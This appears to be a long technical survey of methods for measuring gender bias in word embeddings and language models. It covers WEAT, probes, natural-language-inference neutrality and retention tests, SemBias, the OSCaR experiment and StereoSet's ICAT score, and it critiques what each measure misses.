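$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x, A, B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y, A, B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w, A, B)}$$

A test with eight male names, eight female names and eight words each for career and family gave an effect size of 1.81 in GloVe, with male names closer to career. The effect size for people who took the psychological version was 0.72, but the two figures aren't comparable because one describes variation among words and the other variation among people.

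Suppose *A* contains female words and *B* male words, and the associations are 0.3 for *nurse*, 0.1 for *librarian*, −0.1 for *engineer* and −0.3 for *mechanic*. The averages of the two groups are 0.2 and −0.2, so the top of the fraction is 0.4. The standard deviation of all four values is about 0.224, which gives an effect size of 1.79. Other values give some surprising results:

| Case | *nurse*, *librarian* | *engineer*, *mechanic* | Effect size |
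|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3, 0.1 | −0.1, −0.3 | 1.79 |
| Every association cut by 90% | 0.03, 0.01 | −0.01, −0.03 | 1.79 |
| Same averages, more uniform | 0.2, 0.2 | −0.2, −0.2 | 2 |
| Opposite leans within each group | 0.3, −0.3 | 0.3, −0.3 | 0 |
| No associations | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | undefined |

In the second row, debiasing has removed nine-tenths of every association, but the effect size hasn't changed because the standard deviation shrank by the same factor. Reporting the numerator too would show the reduction, since it falls from 0.4 to 0.04. Schröder and colleagues prove that the effect size always lies between −2 and 2, and that it can be 0 even when individual words are biased, as in the fourth row. They conclude that WEAT can confirm that a bias exists but is a poor measure of its size.

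WEAT also includes a significance test. It splits the target words into two equal groups in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the one between the original groups. Four target words allow only six splits, so the *p*-value can't be lower than 1/6, while sixteen words allow 12,870 splits.

A WEAT score depends heavily on which words are chosen for the test. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) proves that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and that contrived attribute sets can make almost any word look gendered relative to another. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) adds that the score is sensitive to how often the words occur in the training text.

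### Measuring along the direction just removed

After projection, direct bias along the removed direction is always 0. This would also be true of a direction chosen at random, even though removing it would leave the stereotypes almost untouched. A score of 0 therefore confirms that the program did the subtraction correctly, but does not measure stereotypes elsewhere in the embedding.

The measure of indirect bias also has this problem, although it compares neutral words with each other. After projection, *w*⊥ equals *w*, so β is 0 for every pair of neutral words. Yet after hard debiasing, *bookkeeper* was still among the five occupations nearest the *softball* end of the line between *softball* and *football*.

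WEAT can fail in the same way if its word lists overlap with those of the removal method. After hard debiasing, every neutral word is equally similar to the two words in a pair such as *she* and *he*. If *A* and *B* contain only such pairs, every association is 0 and the effect size is undefined, although a program may still output a ratio of rounding errors.

### Neighbours and clusters

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, checked debiased vectors for stereotypes without using the gender direction. They tested the Google News embedding after hard debiasing, and GN-GloVe, which was trained to concentrate gender in the last number of each vector so that users could leave that number out.

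Gonen and Goldberg used the original embeddings to find the 500 words that leaned most towards *he* and the 500 that leaned most towards *she*, leaving out words on each method's list of gendered words. They then used k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors, to split the debiased vectors for these words into two clusters. The algorithm used no gender labels, but for the hard-debiased embedding its clusters matched the original leanings of 92.5% of the words, even though hard debiasing had removed these words' projections on the gender direction. A random split would match about 50%.

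They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male. *Nurse* may no longer be closer to *she* than to *he*, but it can still be close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. For hard debiasing, "before" in the table means the original embedding; for GN-GloVe, it means ordinary GloVe.

| Test | Hard debiasing, before | After | GN-GloVe, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
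| Clusters match original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation of lean with neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Same, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier predicts original lean | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Projection doesn't change the distance between words with equal gender components, so words that shared a stereotype remain neighbours. Gonen and Goldberg argue that this grouping matters more than closeness to *he* or *she*. A program that screens résumés could learn to favour words with male associations without using any explicitly gendered word.

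They also found remaining bias with WEAT. They repeated three of Caliskan and colleagues' gender tests, using first names in all three because the debiasing methods had dealt with words like *girl* and *brother* directly. All three associations were still statistically significant in both embeddings, though the link between gender and science was barely significant in the hard-debiased one (*p* = 0.047).

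These results are strong evidence that projection leaves a lot of gender information in the embedding, but they don't show that all of it is stereotype. The most female-leaning words included *mums* and *breastfeeding*, which the lists of gendered words had missed. The male-leaning ones included *teammates*, *training camp* and *knee surgery*, which would form a cluster in any good embedding because they are all about sport. Bolukbasi and colleagues make a similar point about *mathematician* and *geometry*, which both lean male but are similar for reasons other than gender. An embedding with no gender stereotypes might therefore score well above 50% on the clustering test.

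### Probes

The last row of the table comes from a nonlinear probe trained on 1,000 words and tested on 4,000 others, a setup like that of Ding and colleagues' later classifier test. Testing on new words is essential because a flexible classifier can memorise the words it trained on.

A probe can find gender information spread over many directions, which the direct bias metric can't. It is also more sensitive than clustering, because it is trained to predict gender, while k-means finds whatever grouping is most prominent. The two tests also rank the embeddings differently, since GN-GloVe did better on clustering and hard debiasing did better on the probe.

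A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether another program would use the information the probe found. Accuracy also depends on the labels. If the probe is trained on both stereotyped and factually gendered words, the measured bias will include the gender of words like *mother*, so a test of stereotypes should leave out factually gendered words.

Linear probes have a similar problem to direct bias. INLP and LEACE are designed to make linear classifiers fail, so a linear probe that uses the same words and labels must also fail, even if the embeddings still encode gender nonlinearly. A nonlinear probe, like the small neural network that could still recover gender after INLP, is a better check.

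### Does "doctor" imply "man"?

The measures so far apply to vectors, but people use embeddings inside other programs. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2019) therefore presents a test based on natural language inference, the task in the *matriarch* example.

The test has four steps:

1. Put an occupation into a simple sentence, such as "The driver owns a cabinet".
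2. Replace the occupation with a gendered word to make a second sentence, such as "The man owns a cabinet".
3. Ask a model that uses the embedding how the two sentences are related.
4. Count how often it answers "neutral", the only correct answer, since a driver can have any gender.

When the first sentence was about a driver and the second about a man, a model using GloVe assigned a probability of 50% to entailment and 24% to neutral. When the second sentence was about a woman, it assigned 65% to contradiction. The templates combine 164 occupations, 27 verbs, 184 objects and three pairs of gendered words to produce over two million sentence pairs.

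Dev and colleagues summarise the answers in three ways. Net neutral is the average probability of the neutral answer. Fraction neutral is the share of pairs where neutral is the most likely answer, and a threshold score is the share where its probability exceeds a set value, such as 0.7. All three would be 1 in a model without bias.

| GloVe embedding | Net neutral | Fraction neutral | Above 0.7 |
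|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.387 | 0.394 | 0.114 |
| Gender direction removed | 0.480 | 0.519 | 0.297 |
| Random direction removed | 0.362 | 0.405 | 0.118 |

The last row is a control that removes a random direction, since removing any direction disturbs the model a little and this alone might push its answers towards neutral. The effect was small for GloVe, so most of the improvement came from removing gender. For ELMo, an older contextual embedding, removing gender from all layers raised the share of pairs above 0.7 by 25%, but removing random directions raised it by 83%, so the 25% rise is not good evidence that removing gender reduced bias.

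A model that always answered "neutral" would get a perfect score on this test, so we also need to measure accuracy on ordinary inference questions. For GloVe, that accuracy rose slightly, from 86.98% to 87.20%, so the model had not simply switched to answering "neutral" every time.

The score doesn't distinguish a stereotype from its reverse. In the later OSCaR paper, Dev and colleagues report that a GloVe model predicted, with 84% probability, that "The doctor bought a bagel" entails that a woman bought it and, with 91% probability, that it contradicts that a man did. This is a serious error, but it reverses the usual stereotype that doctors are men. To find the direction of a model's bias, one has to compare its answers for men with its answers for women.

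The score also depends on the text used to train the inference model. The models in the OSCaR paper got roughly 70% of the neutral pairs wrong when trained on one common dataset and over 90% wrong when trained on another, MultiNLI. Because this difference came from the training data, even a perfectly debiased embedding might not reach 1. Comparisons of embeddings should therefore use the same inference model, trained on the same data.

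### When the measures disagree

The choice of measure can change which method looks best. In the OSCaR paper, the WEAT score for occupations (ideally 0) was 0.241 after hard debiasing and 0.618 after plain projection, but projection did better on the neutrality test.

Fersini, Candelieri and Pastore (2023), in *On the Generalization of Projection-Based Gender Debiasing in Word Embedding*, compared measures more systematically. They applied hard debiasing and its gentler, adjustable version to word2vec, FastText and GloVe, and used WEAT and three other measures:

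- **Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB)** trains a classifier to recognise negative words, applies it to words for different groups and measures how unevenly the predicted negativity falls on them. Lower is better.
- **The Embedding Coherence Test (ECT)** ranks neutral words by their similarity to the average male word and again by their similarity to the average female word, then correlates the two rankings. The ideal is 1. It ignores any lean that leaves the order unchanged.
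- **The Bias Analogy Test** uses the SemBias questions, like Kaneko and Bollegala's evaluation.

The table shows some of the results before and after hard debiasing.

| Measure | Word2vec | FastText | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT, career and family | 0.35 → 0.03 | 0.38 → 0.03 | 0.41 → 0.01 |
| RNSB, career and family | 0.0059 → 0.0065 | 0.0026 → 0.0031 | 0.0075 → 0.0036 |
| ECT, career | 0.714 → 1.00 | 0.952 → 0.952 | 0.976 → 1.00 |
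| Analogies, stereotyped pair chosen | 13.4% → 11.6% | 6.5% → 6.1% | 11.5% → 7.9% |
| Analogies, definitional pair chosen | 82.6% → 79.5% | 91.1% → 82.0% | 83.5% → 80.9% |

The stereotype almost disappeared when measured with WEAT, but that drop was close to guaranteed because the test's gendered words were pronouns, which hard debiasing treats directly. On the same topic, RNSB scores got slightly worse in two of the three embeddings, though they mostly improved over all seven topics.

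The fall in definitional answers is better evidence that the embeddings lost factual gender information than that bias remains, which is how Fersini and colleagues interpreted it. Stereotyped answers also fell slightly, and the embeddings more often chose pairs unrelated to gender, such as *cat* and *dog*. The analogy test and WEAT therefore disagree partly because the analogy test measures bias and retention together, while WEAT measures only bias.

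#### What changed under controlled conditions

In *Unpacking Bias*, Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez (2024) examined how researchers set up their comparisons, looking for causes of disagreement. They tested four removal methods on one GloVe embedding with six measures and identified three problems.

The methods used different word lists. Double-Hard Debias removes a direction related to word frequency before applying hard debiasing. It originally changed only the 2,000 most biased words, while other methods changed nearly the whole vocabulary.

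All 40 gendered words in the measures were also among the 44 that the removal methods could learn from, which is like testing students on the questions they practised with. Five words, including *maid* and *heroine*, were exempt from debiasing but were also on the measures' list of words that should be neutral.

The third problem was vector length. Some methods rescale every vector to length 1 before debiasing. This step alone cut the score on RIPA, a measure based on dot products, from 0.227 to 0.034. The WEAT score didn't change, because WEAT uses cosine similarity, which ignores length.

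Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez then gave all the methods the same lists, split 24 gendered word pairs between removal and measurement, and restored the original vector lengths after debiasing. The removal methods now had more similar effects, and the average standard deviation of their results on each measure fell from 0.162 to 0.053.

| Controls | Average spread between methods | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
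| None | 0.162 | |
| Same word lists only | 0.092 | 0.16 |
| No shared words only | 0.120 | 0.23 |
| Original lengths restored only | 0.155 | 0.92 |
| All three | 0.053 | 0.04 |

They call the combined reduction significant, but its p-value of 0.04 is above their stated threshold of 0.005. The average also combines measures with very different scales, so the exact size of the reduction means little.

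The controls removed an unfair advantage that hard debiasing had in the rankings. Without the controls, it came first on all six measures. With them, it came first on only two, both versions of WEAT, and each of the other three methods came first on at least one measure. Hard debiasing's reduction in one WEAT score fell from 0.756 to 0.376, while Double-Hard Debias's reduction grew from 0.058 to 0.317.

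### Choosing a measure and a target

At least one measure should share neither its direction nor its word list with the removal method. Which measures qualify depends on the method:

| Removal method | Measure that is bound to improve | More independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Projection or hard debiasing | Direct bias along the same direction | Clustering, or WEAT with unused names |
| INLP or LEACE | Linear probe with the same words and labels | Nonlinear probe, or the neutrality test |
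| OSCaR | Angle between the gender and occupation directions | Neutrality test with unused occupations |

Running the same measure on the original embedding also shows how much bias there was to remove, and running it on one with a random direction removed shows how much of the change comes from disturbing the vectors.

Researchers need to choose the target value before they see the results, since otherwise they can easily settle on whichever value the method reached. Zero is the natural target if *nurse* should be equally similar to male and female words. Parity suits measures that count outcomes, such as how often a program chooses *he* or *she* when a sentence gives no clue about gender.

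A population share is harder to use as a target. A high correlation with labour statistics doesn't show that the associations in the embedding are the right size, because halving them all leaves the correlation unchanged. Measuring each occupation's distance from a regression line like the one Garg and colleagues fitted can identify occupations that go beyond the general pattern, but it can't show whether the whole pattern is too strong, because the line comes from the biased embedding. It is simpler to compare two shares, such as the percentage of women among the workers a model generates and the percentage in the real occupation.

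For the neutrality test, the target is 1 even if the aim is to keep true population shares, because its sentences are about individuals.

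## Measuring the gender information that survives

Researchers have often used general tests of embedding quality to check whether debiasing has done damage. A word-similarity test compares the similarity of word pairs in the embedding with people's ratings of the same pairs. An analogy test consists of questions such as "*Paris* is to *France* as *Rome* is to what?" A task test measures how well a program works when it uses the embedding. All three can show whether the embedding still works for ordinary purposes, but they are poor at detecting a loss of factual gender information because very few of their questions depend on it.

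### Why general tests miss the loss

Few pairs in word-similarity tests involve gender, and Kaneko and Bollegala give a rough idea of how few. They searched six tests for pairs that involve one gender, such as *baby* and *mother*, and added the counterpart, *baby* and *father*, with the same rating. This added 212 pairs to the original 7,222, or about 3%. In a test of rare words, it added 8 pairs to 2,034.

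Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 30 depend on gender, and an embedding gets 70% of each kind right. If debiasing makes it fail every gender question, its overall score falls only from 70% to 67.9%, so a partial loss of gender information would be hard to tell from noise.

A lower score can be an improvement. In one of the six tests, people rated *sexy* as more similar to *lady* and *girl* than to *man* and *guy*, so an embedding without that stereotype would agree less with the ratings and score lower.

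In Dev and colleagues' comparison of OSCaR with three other methods, general scores changed little after debiasing. An inference model trained on GloVe had an F1 score, out of 100 on ordinary inference questions, of 87.3 before debiasing, 87.1 after plain projection, 86.9 after OSCaR and 85.9 after INLP. Word-similarity and analogy scores also fell by no more than about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But INLP cut the share of correct answers on entailments that depend on gender by 17 points.

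Hard debiasing was the exception, lowering F1 to 83.3. But it kept more of the gender entailments than projection or INLP did, so F1 also ranked the methods in the wrong order.

### SemBias

SemBias, the analogy test that Kaneko and Bollegala used, asks about gender directly. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) created it for *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, the paper that introduced GN-GloVe. Each question offers four pairs of words:

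- a factual pair, such as *waiter* and *waitress*
- a stereotyped pair, such as *doctor* and *nurse*
- two pairs unrelated to gender, such as *dog* and *cat*, or *cup* and *lid*

A program subtracts one vector from the other in each pair and chooses the pair whose difference is most similar to *he* − *she*:

$$\text{answer} = \arg\max_{(a,\,b)}\; \cos(\textit{he} - \textit{she},\; a - b)$$

Combining 22 factual pairs with 20 stereotyped ones gives 440 questions. Two of the factual pairs were not among the words used to train GN-GloVe, and the 40 questions containing those pairs form a held-out set. This set tests whether a method keeps the gender information in words it was not given.

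| Embedding | Factual | Stereotyped | Unrelated | Factual, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 80.2% | 10.9% | 8.9% | 57.5% |
| Hard debiasing | 84.1% | 6.4% | 9.5% | 25% |
| GN-GloVe | 97.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% | 75% |
| Kaneko and Bollegala's method on GloVe | 84.3% | 8.0% | 7.7% | 65% |
| Kaneko and Bollegala's method on GN-GloVe | 98.4% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 82.5% |

These scores come from Kaneko and Bollegala's paper, but the stereotyped and unrelated figures for hard debiasing are given here in the order Zhao and colleagues first published them. Kaneko and Bollegala swap the two. The original order is also more plausible, because hard debiasing removes the gender difference between words like *doctor* and *nurse*.

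Hard debiasing looks slightly better than GloVe on the full set and far worse on the held-out one. It apparently kept the gender information in pairs on its lists but lost much of it in other pairs. Zhao and colleagues found that GloVe scored 70.8% on a large general analogy test both before and after hard debiasing.

Half-sibling regression, which uses the vectors of gendered words to predict and remove gender in other words, shows the same problem more starkly. *A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations* (2019) reports that it gave factual answers to 85.9% of the questions in the full set, the best result among the methods it compared that edit a finished embedding. On the held-out set it answered only four of 40 questions factually (10%), the worst result. Yet when Ding and colleagues tested seven embeddings on SimLex, a word-similarity test, half-sibling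 regression scored highest, at 0.397 compared with 0.347 for the original embedding.

The held-out set has only 40 questions, though, and they reuse just two factual pairs, so a method that happens to handle one pair badly can lose half its score. Ding and colleagues also got 32.5% for hard debiasing, while Zhao and colleagues got 25%.

SemBias also records only which pair is most similar to *he* − *she*. If the similarities are 0.6 for the factual pair and 0.3 for the stereotyped one, and debiasing cuts them to 0.06 and 0.03, the result stays the same even though most of the gender information is gone. The test doesn't work after plain projection along the line from *he* to *she*, because the two words then have the same vector, so *he* − *she* is zero and has no direction to compare with.

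GN-GloVe's high score appears to apply to the whole vector, including the number that stores gender. A user who drops that number to get a gender-neutral embedding would presumably lose much of the factual gender information too.

### WEAT*

Dev and colleagues designed WEAT* to measure how strongly an embedding links words that share a factual gender. It uses the same formula as the association test WEAT but replaces the stereotyped words, so a high score is good. One target group is *man*, *male*, *boy*, *brother*, *him*, *his* and *son*, and the other contains their female counterparts. The test measures how much closer each group lies to attribute words of its own gender than to those of the other.

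The score has three versions, each with different attribute words. One uses only *he* and *she*. Another uses 59 words of each gender, such as *duke* and *duchess*. The third uses 700 mostly male and 700 mostly female first names from US records. With randomly chosen words, the score averaged 0.001 over 1,000 trials, with a standard deviation of 0.33, so a score of 0.3 is no evidence that any gender information is left.

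The scale is harder to read than it looks. Suppose the two groups' average associations lie a distance *g* above and below the overall average, and the words within each group have a standard deviation of *σ*. The variance of all the words together is then *g*² + *σ*², so WEAT's formula becomes

$$d = \frac{2g}{\sqrt{g^2 + \sigma^2}} = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}, \qquad r = \frac{g}{\sigma}$$

| *r* | Score |
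|---|---|
| 4 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |

Halving the gap between male and female words, from an *r* of 4 to an *r* of 2, lowers the WEAT* score by only 0.15. If debiasing shrinks the spread within the groups by the same proportion as the gap, the score doesn't fall at all. The score therefore measures how cleanly an embedding separates the genders, and it can drop only slightly from a high value even when the embedding has lost much of its gender information.

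### The Sentence Inference Retention Test

Dev and colleagues also wanted to know whether a program could still use factual gender. Their Sentence Inference Retention Test (SIRT) is built like the neutrality test, but its first sentence has a gendered word instead of an occupation, so "neutral" is now a wrong answer. It has two sets of about 47,000 sentence pairs each:

- In the entailment set, "The lady bought a bagel" is followed by "The woman bought a bagel".
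- In the contradiction set, the same sentence is followed by "The man bought a bagel", which contradicts it if both describe the same purchase.

The templates combine gendered words with 27 verbs and 184 objects, leaving out absurd combinations such as a man eating a car. Entailment depends on the order of the two sentences, because a mother is a woman but a woman may not be a mother. The first sentence therefore uses one of 12 words, such as *father*, *queen* or *matriarch*, and the second uses only *man*, *male*, *woman* or *female*.

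Each of the 12 words has two correct partners, so the entailment set contains at most 24 different pairings of gendered words. Sentence pairs that differ only in whether they mention a bagel or a cabinet add little new information about gender. At least one label is also debatable, because the set includes *girl*, and a girl is not always a woman.

Dev and colleagues calculate two scores for each set. Fraction Entail is the share of pairs for which entailment is the model's most likely answer, and Net Entail is the average probability it gives to entailment. If the probabilities are 50% for entailment, 30% for neutral and 20% for contradiction, the pair counts as 1 in Fraction Entail and 0.5 in Net Entail. Fraction Contradict and Net Contradict are the equivalent scores for contradiction.

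SIRT is useful alongside the neutrality test because a model that always answered "neutral" would score 100% on the neutrality test but 0% on both parts of SIRT.

### The OSCaR experiment

The 2020 experiment used models that are now old, but it is still a useful example of measuring bias and retention together. All four methods started from the direction between *he* and *she*. OSCaR, which rotates the embedding to put gender and occupation at right angles, also needed an occupation direction. Dev and colleagues estimated it from ten words, including *scientist*, *nurse* and *banker*, and tested it on other occupations. The table shows the results for GloVe.

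| Measure | None | Projection | Hard debiasing | INLP | OSCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bias** | | | | | |
| WEAT, occupations (ideal 0) | 1.768 | 0.618 | 0.241 | 0.495 | 0.235 |
| WEAT, work and home (ideal 0) | 0.535 | 0.168 | 0.157 | 0.117 | 0.170 |
| WEAT, maths and art (ideal 0) | 0.788 | 0.282 | 0.273 | 0.192 | 0.307 |
| Embedding Coherence Test (ideal 1) | 0.778 | 0.982 | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.980 |
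| Neutral pairs right | 29.6% | 39.7% | 32.7% | 53.9% | 41.4% |
| **Retention** | | | | | |
| WEAT*, *he* and *she* | 1.845 | 0.385 | 1.667 | 0.789 | 1.361 |
| WEAT*, gendered words | 1.856 | 1.207 | 1.554 | 1.368 | 1.396 |
| WEAT*, names | 1.874 | 1.389 | 0.822 | 0.873 | 1.543 |
| Entailments right | 96.7% | 86.5% | 89.1% | 79.3% | 91.1% |
| Contradictions right | 88.8% | 71.3% | 75.2% | 63.4% | 75.9% |

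OSCaR improves on plain projection because it removed about as much bias and kept more factual gender information on all five retention measures. It had the lowest score of the four methods on the WEAT test for occupations, which measures the association OSCaR was designed to break, but that test uses only six occupation words. It did no better than projection on the other two WEAT tests.

None of the methods came close to keeping all the useful gender information. OSCaR still lost 13 percentage points on contradictions. INLP improved the most on the neutrality test but lost 25 points on contradictions, so part of its improvement may come from answering "neutral" more often in general.

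Projection lowered WEAT* for gendered words by about a third, from 1.856 to 1.207. By the formula above, this means the gap between male and female words fell by more than two-thirds relative to the spread within each group. The score of 0.385 for *he* and *she* is probably an effect of rounding or scaling, since exact projection makes those two vectors identical.

INLP did better than projection on one kind of retention test, WEAT* for gendered words, but worse on the other, SIRT. The likely reason is that INLP exempts a list of 1,425 words from debiasing. According to the paper's supplement, Dev and colleagues removed the words in the sentence templates from this list, but they don't mention doing so for the longer word lists in WEAT*. SIRT is therefore probably the better guide to how INLP treats words that aren't on the list.

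Hard debiasing's rank depends on which SIRT score one reads:

| Measure | None | Projection | Hard debiasing | INLP | OSCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction Entail | 96.7% | 86.5% | 89.1% | 79.3% | 91.1% |
| Net Entail | 89.5% | 81.0% | 66.8% | 74.8% | 84.5% |
| Fraction Contradict | 88.8% | 71.3% | 75.2% | 63.4% | 75.9% |
| Net Contradict | 84.0% | 71.5% | 54.4% | 62.4% | 74.7% |

Hard debiasing ranked second among the four methods by the fractions but last by the averages. Its model usually gave the right answer, but with much less confidence. The lower confidence would hardly affect a program that always takes the most likely answer, but it would affect one that acts only when the probability is high.

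#### Why hard debiasing keeps listed words and loses names

Hard debiasing had the best WEAT* scores of any method for *he* and *she* and for gendered words, but the worst for names. Incomplete word lists explain why it removed the gender component from names, but not why it scored so low on them, since plain projection removes the same component from every name and still scored much higher.

The equalise step probably accounts for much of the difference. Take three made-up vectors in which the first number is the gender direction and the second is some other trait that also differs between men and women:

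- *brother* = (0.5, 0.3, 0.8)
- *sister* = (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8)
- *John* = (0.4, 0.4, 0.8)

Projection sets the first number to 0 in all three vectors, but *John* still shares the second trait with *brother*. Hard debiasing also sets *John*'s first number to 0, then equalises *brother* and *sister*. This makes them identical except in the first number, and so removes the second trait from both. The table gives the dot products without rescaling *John*.

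| Treatment | *John*–*brother* | *John*–*sister* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Projection | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |

*Brother* and *sister* remain easy to tell apart after hard debiasing, so a test of listed words gives a high score, even though *John* is in principle equally close to both. In the real experiment, some of the link to names remained, partly because the list of equalised pairs included *brother*–*sister* and *son*–*daughter* but not *man*–*woman*.

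Losing the gender information in names counts as damage only if the user wants to keep it. Someone preparing an embedding to rank job applicants might welcome the loss. But Dev and colleagues use names partly as a stand-in for the many other gendered words that no list will cover, and it is harder to defend losing gender information from those words.

They also tried estimating the gender direction from common names instead of *he* and *she*. WEAT* for gendered words was then 1.705 after projection and 1.857 after OSCaR, which is almost the original score. They give no bias scores for these embeddings, so it is unclear whether this is an improvement. A direction that fits the stereotypes poorly would also leave factual gender intact, because using it would remove little of either.

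#### RoBERTa

The results for RoBERTa, the contextual model, look much better.

| Measure | None | Projection | Hard debiasing | INLP | OSCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral pairs right | 32.1% | 41.8% | 35.6% | 44.0% | 58.8% |
| Entailments right | 98.4% | 99.7% | 98.6% | 97.1% | 99.0% |
| Contradictions right | 97.7% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 96.4% | 99.7% |
| F1 on ordinary questions | 90.5 | 90.8 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 90.7 |

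OSCaR had by far the best neutrality score. Every method kept nearly all of the factual gender information, and three of the four improved on the original model. But SIRT can't distinguish methods that all score close to 100%, and this version of the experiment was easy because the later training could restore what the edit had removed.

In a separate test, Dev and colleagues applied the methods to RoBERTa's embeddings without retraining the model. They measured the difference between women and men in how well their professions could be recognized from their biographies. The gap was 0.19 originally, 0.18 after hard debiasing, 0.15 after projection, 0.14 after OSCaR and 0.13 after INLP. OSCaR had led by a wide margin on the neutrality test, but here it came second to INLP. This test measures only bias, so it doesn't show how much factual gender information the methods removed here.

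### Retention of true shares

All of these retention tests are about words and names with a gender. None covers statistical associations, such as the real share of women among nurses, and WEAT and the neutrality test count such a link as bias however accurate it is. Someone who has decided to keep true shares needs a different test. The comparison with labour statistics that Garg and colleagues and others made could supply one, if researchers ran it both before and after debiasing:

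1. Choose occupations with reliable official counts, and keep them out of the word lists that the removal method uses.
2. Measure how far each occupation leans towards female or male words in the original embedding and in the debiased one.
3. Compare both sets of leanings with the real percentages of women.

A correlation alone isn't enough for the last step, because it stays the same when every leaning shrinks by the same factor. The slope of the line through the points shrinks too, falling by four-fifths if leanings of 0.25, 0 and −0.25 become 0.05, 0 and −0.05. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) reported the slope instead of the correlation for a test with biographies, because the correlation was about 0.7 for every model.

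*Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) reports such flattening in BERT-type models. Before mitigation, male terms led to probabilities of about 0.70 to 0.80 for *engineer* and *scientist*. Afterwards, the probabilities for most occupations fell between 0.45 and 0.55. The occupations might keep their order within that narrow band, but the probabilities can no longer reflect the size of the real differences between them.

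A few studies have measured the correlation before and after an intervention. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* measured it for a GloVe embedding and 62 occupations in the United Kingdom, before and after removing the direction between *himself* and *herself*. Webster and colleagues measured it for BERT Large and US statistics, using two tasks. One tested whether the model treated *she* as referring to a person with a given occupation. The other tested whether the model rated a sentence about a nurse, for example, as more similar to the same sentence about a man or a woman. Their interventions were dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and counterfactual augmentation, which adds training sentences with the genders swapped.

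| Model and task | Intervention | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, similarity to gendered words | Projection | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| BERT Large, reference of *she* | Dropout | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| BERT Large, reference of *she* | Counterfactual augmentation | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| BERT Large, sentence similarity | Dropout | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| BERT Large, sentence similarity | Counterfactual augmentation | 0.56 | 0.06 |

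Both papers count the falls as success, but a user who wanted to keep the true gender shares of occupations would count them as a loss. The loss was large in GloVe, where the proportion of variation explained fell from 32% to 3%. The remaining correlation of 0.18 was not statistically significant, but with only 62 occupations the true value could be anywhere from just below zero to about 0.4. Part of the fall was also to be expected, because the gendered words used to measure it were closely related to the pronouns used to remove the bias.

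The BERT results depend heavily on the task. Dropout weakened the link more for the reference of *she*, while counterfactual augmentation weakened it more for sentence similarity. The 0.06 is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.21 over five training runs. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) has a sounder design because it measured the correlation for several copies of BERT that started from different random values, with five reference models for each copy.

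A method that removed only the exaggerations should raise the correlation, because the occupations would move closer to the line that fits the real shares. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020) found that BERT has some associations that reflect the workforce, which such a method would keep, and others that come from stereotypes, which it would remove.

Researchers sometimes don't run this test even when they have everything they need for it. In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) found a correlation of about 0.4 between the gender shares of occupations in US labour statistics and the gender leanings of those occupations in a small language model's embeddings. They then applied INLP, but judged the damage by how well the model predicted text and how much the similarities between words had changed. By those measures, three rounds did little harm and performance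 began to suffer at the fourth. Repeating the correlation after each round would have shown when the embeddings lost the information about real gender shares.

The newest comparison of this kind, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, examined ordinary training instead of a debiasing method. It followed OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, from its base version through three further stages of training. At each stage, the model wrote stories about workers in 15 occupations without being told their gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that it made the worker a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the base model had made half of the workers women, the final model would have made about 76% of them women.

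The model already chose women more often than the labour statistics would suggest for all but the most male-dominated occupations, and each stage widened the gap. It still chose women most often for secretaries and nurses, and least often for carpenters and mechanics. A shift like this would barely change a correlation and might barely change a slope, so a test of true shares should also report the average difference between the model's percentages and the real ones.

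## Combining the two measurements on one scale

If one debiasing method removes more stereotype than another and also keeps more factual gender information, it is better on any sensible scale. More often, each method does better on one of the two measures, so choosing between them means deciding how much information loss to accept for a given reduction in bias. A joint score builds that decision into its formula, where readers can easily overlook it.

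### ICAT

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) introduced an early joint score, the idealized context association test (ICAT). Crowd workers in the United States wrote 16,995 test items about gender, profession, race and religion. Each item gives a language model a stereotyped option, an anti-stereotyped option and a meaningless one. For the sentence "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are *soft*, *determined* and *fish*.

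The score combines two percentages. The language modelling score, *lms*, is how often the model ranks a meaningful option above the meaningless one, and should be 100. The stereotype score, *ss*, is how often it ranks the stereotyped option above the anti-stereotyped one, and should be 50.

$$\text{ICAT} = lms \times \frac{\min(ss,\; 100 - ss)}{50}$$

The fraction is 1 when the model is balanced and 0 when it always picks the stereotype or always picks its opposite. An ideal model gets 100, a fully biased one gets 0, and one that chooses at random gets 50.

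| Model | *lms* | *ss* | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 83.6 | 56.4 | 73.0 |
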